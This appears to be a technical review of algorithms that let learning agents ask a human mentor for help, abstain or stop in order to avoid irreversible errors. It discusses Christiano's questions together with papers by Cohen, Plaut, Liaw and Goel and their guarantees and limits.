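Christiano calls this opacity. One possible solution is to have the system generate questions that it expects to answer badly, but it is hard to tell which bad answers training can fix. People's answers vary, so even a good predictor sometimes gives a low probability to what a person says. The useful measure is how much worse the system predicts than a good predictor would, but nobody has a good predictor to compare it with. Even assuming that the good predictor can tell which questions the system will answer badly, Christiano doesn't have a solution.

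When a committee of networks serves as the list of hypotheses, there is no guarantee that any member is right. Suppose each of five networks has a 20% chance of being wrong on some rare yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong about 0.03% of the time. If the errors have the same cause, such as a gap in the training data, all five may be wrong together 20% of the time. The agent then doesn't ask, because the networks all agree. Adding members doesn't help. Neither does a confidence threshold, since Chernova and Veloso's agent stopped asking too early for a similar reason.

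*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) shows how an agent can decide when to ask if its hypotheses are explicit. The agent keeps a weighted list of models of the person it imitates, who may act at random. Its probability of taking an action is the lowest probability that any of the leading models assigns to that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the person.

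If one model gives left a 70% chance and right 30%, and another gives each 50%, the lowest values are 50% for left and 30% for right. These add up to 80%, so the agent asks the remaining 20% of the time. At the stone pillar, where well-trained models all give each side 50%, the lowest values add up to 100% and the agent doesn't ask.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent asks less and less often, and that events that are very unlikely when the person is in charge stay unlikely when the agent is. Neither the environment nor the person has to restart. But the list of models must include the person's true policy, and the designer has to estimate that policy's initial weight to decide which models count as leading.

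The toy example has 531,441 models of someone who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Over 32,768 steps, the agent asked about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. No client wanted a restaurant on most steps, and the agent asked on roughly 4% of the steps when one did. A computer can easily check half a million models, but a neural network has far too many possible settings to check them all.

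### Questions that form a tree

In a harder version of Christiano's problem, the system's answers depend on its answers to other questions. Suppose a person wants to know how many prime numbers have 100 binary digits. They could ask the system how many start with 10 and how many start with 11, then add the two numbers. To predict the answer for 10, the system predicts what a person would say after asking about 100 and 101, and so on.

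Suppose the system gives an absurdly large count for primes that start with 100100. If it can predict that it will give this answer, the error carries over to the count for 10010, then to 1001, and eventually to the total, so the day goes badly even though nobody asked about 100100.

With strings of up to 100 digits, the tree contains about 2.5 × 10³⁰ questions, so a random check has essentially no chance of finding the error. The elimination bound of n − 1 doesn't depend on the number of questions, but the system would still have to find a disagreement. Waiting for contentious questions to arrive may not work because the system only predicts what would happen if someone asked them. Looking for them in the tree would require the kind of powerful search that the mixture scheme is meant to avoid.

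Christiano considers this version much harder to solve and harder to state precisely. He is particularly interested in it because he wants to train systems that build their answers to hard questions from their answers to easier ones. He thinks the lack of a solution would be a real challenge to that plan.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Recent theory deals more directly with irreversible errors. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over a run, and it can ask a mentor what to do.

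The paper's first result is that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the length of the run, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own right action, so an answer about one section gives no information about the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and each wrong action adds a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000, or 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that guesses for a million steps is wrong about 500,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

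Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove a positive result for agents that also have to earn reward and never get a reset. It needs two main assumptions:

- The mentor's policy belongs to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense, when mistakes aren't costly.
- What the mentor does in one state is nearly as good in a similar state. If the states are a distance D apart, using the mentor's action from the other state costs at most L · D. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization.

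At each step, a standard learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent finds the nearest state in which the mentor has chosen that action. If that state is further away than a threshold, the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor says. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also occasionally asks at random, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving. Because the rule depends on distance rather than confidence, an overconfident agent still asks in unfamiliar states.

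The proof multiplies the number of wrong actions by the most that each can cost. If the run has T steps and n numbers describe a state, then, leaving out constants and logarithms:

- The agent takes about T^(1/(2n+2)) wrong actions.
- Each adds at most about L · T^(−1/(n+1)) to the risk, because the agent acts only near familiar states.
- The total added risk is therefore about L · T^(−1/(2n+2)), which approaches zero for longer runs.

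With n = 1, L = 1 and a million steps, the agent takes about 32 wrong actions, each adding a risk of at most 0.001, for a total of at most about 0.03. Over a trillion steps, it takes about 1,000 wrong actions, but each adds a risk of at most one in a million, so the total falls to at most about 0.001.

The same algorithm earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The expected shortfall over the whole run is at most about T times the added risk, so the average shortfall per step also approaches zero.

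The number of questions is on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). As a share of the steps, it also approaches zero, but very slowly if n is large. Over a million steps, the formula gives a share of 3% for n = 1, 53% for n = 10 and 93% for n = 100. With n = 10, the share would fall to 1% only after 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't ready for practical use. The agent also has to measure perfectly how similar two states are, which they compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

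Local generalization also rules out the case that worries Christiano, in which a single exception is surrounded by ordinary questions. Without an assumption like this, any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake. The 2024 paper proves that avoiding every mistake can be impossible even when the set of policies is simple.

### When there is nobody to ask

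If no mentor is available, the agent may still be able to do nothing. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, give the agent two options: abstain, which always earns zero, or follow an existing policy, which earns at most 1 per step but may lose any amount. The policy is known to work for one familiar input, and its reward changes at a limited rate as inputs get further from that one.

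An agent that always tries the policy on its first step can have an infinite expected loss if extreme inputs are common enough. But an agent that always abstains can also miss out on reward. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, every input is at a distance of 1,000 from the familiar one, and the reward can fall by 1 per unit of distance. The agent could lose 999 points by trying the policy once, or miss out on 1,000 by never trying it, and it can't learn which is the case by abstaining.

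Liaw and Plaut's algorithm therefore tries the policy only within a trusted region around the familiar input, and stops using it wherever the results show that the policy does harm. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the algorithm's average loss per step, compared with the best choices, approaches zero. As in the setting with a mentor, the bound on the loss gets much worse as the number of dimensions grows.

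Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, also use elimination by disagreement, but without comparing every hypothesis. Their agent learns from demonstrations in one environment and then must act in another, where the same actions may have different effects. It also has recordings of the expert in the new environment, but these show only the states and not the actions.

The agent follows one policy that fits all the demonstrations. A small group of other policies that fit them serves as validators, and the agent stops as soon as any validator would act differently. To see why a small group can be enough, suppose the true expert and 99 validators are all random draws from the same distribution of policies. By symmetry, the chance that the expert is the first of the 100 to disagree with the agent is at most 1%. So in at least 99% of runs, the agent stops no later than its first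 departure from the expert. The expert isn't a random draw, but Goel and colleagues prove that a suitable way of choosing the validators gives nearly the same guarantee for any expert in the set.

For deterministic policies, the agent needs on the order of log |Π| / ε² recorded runs of each kind, where |Π| is the number of possible policies and ε is the permitted error. This assumes that the total cost of a run is bounded. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies and ε = 0.1, that is about 70,000 runs, ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors, while the elimination bound is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 answers. The requirement is much smaller partly because Goel and colleagues allow a small average error, whereas the elimination bound applies when no mistake is allowed on any input.

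The recordings must come from an expert who has already worked in the new environment, and an error too rare to appear in them could still go unnoticed. Costs also count only until the agent stops, which is reasonable for a car that can pull over but less so for a kart taking a bend at full speed.
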